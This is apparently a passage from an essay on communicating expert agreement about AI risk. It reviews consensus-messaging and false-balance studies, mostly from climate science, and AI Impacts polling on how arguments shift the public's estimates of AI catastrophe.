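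The events of 2026 give some support to both Yudkowsky and Grace. Yudkowsky is right that the alarm hasn't created common knowledge, since the president calls it a hoax. But a great many people became willing to speak without that common knowledge, which supports Grace. AI also differs from an office fire, where everyone knows where the exit is. The people who warned about AI in 2026 agreed that it was dangerous but disagreed about what to do. Some wanted a ban, some a slower pace and some better evaluators.

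### Telling people that scientists agree

If no event makes agreement obvious, someone could tell the public how many experts agree. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (*Science Communication*, February 2026) reports two experiments that did this. The messages were about agreement on beneficial AI, not on danger.

The messages worked indirectly. People who read them thought scientists agreed more, which led to more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope. Those beliefs and that hope in turn increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness. Beliefs mattered more among people who doubted that scientists can work together effectively, while hope mattered more among people who thought they can. A message about danger would presumably have to work through worry instead, so these results are a poor guide to its effects.

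The experiments draw on the gateway belief model, which Sander van der Linden and colleagues developed to explain opinion about climate change. According to *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015), people who learn how many scientists agree become more likely to believe that climate change is real, human-caused and worrying. These beliefs then make them more likely to support public action.

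Telling people that climate scientists agree changes their perception of the consensus much more than their own beliefs about climate change. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, told some of 10,527 people that 97% of climate scientists agree that climate change is happening and that humans cause it. This raised perceived consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to put the average reader above about 68% of the control group. It raised beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, which put the average reader above 52% to 54%. The effect on worry was 0.05 and may have been zero, and the message didn't directly raise support for public action. Two earlier meta-analyses also found a large effect on perceived consensus and small effects on belief and worry.

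Some participants also read that 88% of a group of climate experts call climate change a crisis. Adding this second figure did not make the message more effective. It is more like a warning about AI than the first figure is, because it describes how alarmed experts are and not just what they think is true.

### Doubts about the gateway

The main statistical objection to the model is that random assignment can show that a message changed perceived consensus, but not that perceived consensus then changed anything else. Suppose a message raises perceived consensus by 20 points, and people typically score 1 point higher on belief in climate change for every 10 points of perceived consensus. The model would estimate that the message raises belief by 2 points. But people who trust science may be more likely both to think scientists agree and to accept climate change. If that explains the whole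 correlation, raising perceived consensus won't affect belief.

Telling people that scientists agree does not always change their beliefs. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* (Kerr and Wilson, 2018) describes an experiment in which the researcher Graham Dixon told people that 90% of scientists consider genetically modified food safe. People then perceived more scientific agreement, but their beliefs about safety did not change overall. A statistical model still found that the message affected beliefs indirectly, through perceived consensus. Kerr and Wilson note that several climate studies also found no change in belief, which casts doubt on whether perceived consensus influences beliefs. Their own experiment, with 696 psychology students in New Zealand, supported a causal link, though they think a single message may have a limited effect.

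A simpler worry about the first step is that people who have just read "97%" may repeat that number when asked how many scientists agree, or give the answer the researchers seem to want. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* addresses this concern and concludes that the messages do correct misperceptions. Kerr and Wilson tried to reduce the problem by putting a science quiz between the message and the questions.

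Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who studies how group loyalties shape beliefs about science, doubts that laboratory results carry over to ordinary life, where people hear rival messages for years and are constantly reminded which side their friends are on. *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026) answers part of this objection, since researchers talked briefly with 158 Americans on their doorsteps. But the sample was small, and the conversations didn't include anyone arguing the other side.

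### Agreement as evidence about scientists

Near-unanimous agreement may mean that a field knows its subject well, or that its members repeat one another. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, tested which explanation people infer. They asked 2,545 Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed about human-caused climate change, and to rate the scientists at each level.

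In the control group, each extra percentage point of agreement among scientists raised belief in climate change by about a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. It also made the scientists who agreed seem 0.15 points more skilled and 0.11 points more biased. When agreement rose from 97% to 99%, 54% of participants became less convinced. Some may have found the near-unanimity suspicious, but small random changes would lower about half of all answers, so this figure is weak evidence that near-unanimity backfires.

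People who also read a paragraph about the long history of climate science believed in climate change slightly more, by about 2 points. This suggests that it can help to tell people how scientists reached their view, as well as how many hold it.

Americans trust AI scientists less than they trust climate scientists. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) report a trustworthiness rating of 2.97 out of 5 for AI scientists in 2025, compared with 3.62 for climate scientists in 2023. Americans also rated AI scientists as more biased. Suspicious people may be quicker to see agreement among experts as collusion. But party loyalty was a smaller obstacle to trust in AI science than it is for climate science, at least before the arguments of 2026.

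### One expert from each side

Quoting one expert from each side creates false balance when it makes a small minority look as large as the majority. A reporter can find one expert on each side whether scientists split 97 to 3 or 50 to 50, so readers can't tell from the two quotes how scientists are divided.

An article that presents one scientist from each side will mislead readers who assume the two were chosen at random. A random pair would include one from each side about 6% of the time if 97% of scientists agreed, and 50% of the time if they were evenly split. For these readers, the article raises the odds of an even split, relative to 97% agreement, by a factor of more than eight.

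Kerr and Wilson cite experiments in which climate news reports that gave sceptics too much space lowered readers' estimates of how far scientists agree. Students in their own experiment initially thought about 79% of climate scientists agreed that humans cause climate change. Those who then read that 63% agree lowered their estimate to 67%, while those who read 97% raised theirs to 92%. On genetically modified food, the 63% message did not change estimates, because students had already guessed 64%.

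A list of names can have a similar effect. *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* (Dolan, 2025) describes two experiments in which Americans saw a fabricated petition suggesting that thousands of scientists reject human-caused climate change. The petition lowered perceived consensus in both experiments. In the larger one, with 755 people, it also lowered belief, concern and willingness to support action, even though the participants were mostly liberal and well educated. These further effects were less predictable than those of accurate consensus messages.

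The 2023 letter that called AI a force for good drew about as many signatures as the July 2026 letter on pacing AI. A reader who compares the totals might wrongly conclude that experts are evenly divided.

### When there is no 97%

Climate communicators can report a measured consensus, but AI researchers disagree about how likely catastrophe is. Because they disagree about a probability, they don't divide neatly into two camps. A researcher who gives 4% and another who gives 12% differ by a factor of three, but both think disaster is unlikely but possible.

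Pairing Geoffrey Hinton with LeCun therefore misleads in a different way from pairing a climate scientist with a sceptic. It leaves out the many researchers in between who expect AI to do more good than harm but still put the chance of disaster at several per cent. Readers may conclude that a researcher has to be either terrified or dismissive.

An honest message would have to describe the range of expert views. Based on the 2023 AI Impacts survey, it could read, "Among AI researchers who responded, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome and 62% saw a smaller chance, while most thought good outcomes more likely than bad." A campaigner could accurately quote just the 38%, and a company just the 62%. Reporting the whole range might also make the researchers look less skilled if people judge them as Orchinik's participants judged climate scientists, even though disagreement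 may be the reasonable response to weak evidence.

No published experiment appears to have shown people how AI experts disagree about catastrophe and measured the effect on their beliefs. In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) showed some of their 1,035 American participants tweets with competing views of AI, but the tweets were about image generators and art.

The closest study on AI risk is an informal poll by AI Impacts, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read an argument that AI is risky, and estimated again. In the first round, each argument was followed by counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split this uneven would happen about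 once in 80 tries.

In the main round, with 500 people and no counterarguments, 20% went up and 15% went down. The change in direction suggests that counterarguments matter a good deal. But people were not randomly assigned to see them, and the results are noisy. People found a dummy argument about AI making music more compelling than most of the real ones.

Of all the arguments, the one from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. It was that experts give "substantial" credence to human extinction, with 5% as an example. A reader of the results pointed out that this was probably because many participants had started above 5%. Their median estimate was 11% and their average was 24%, so learning that experts say 5% gave them a reason to worry less.
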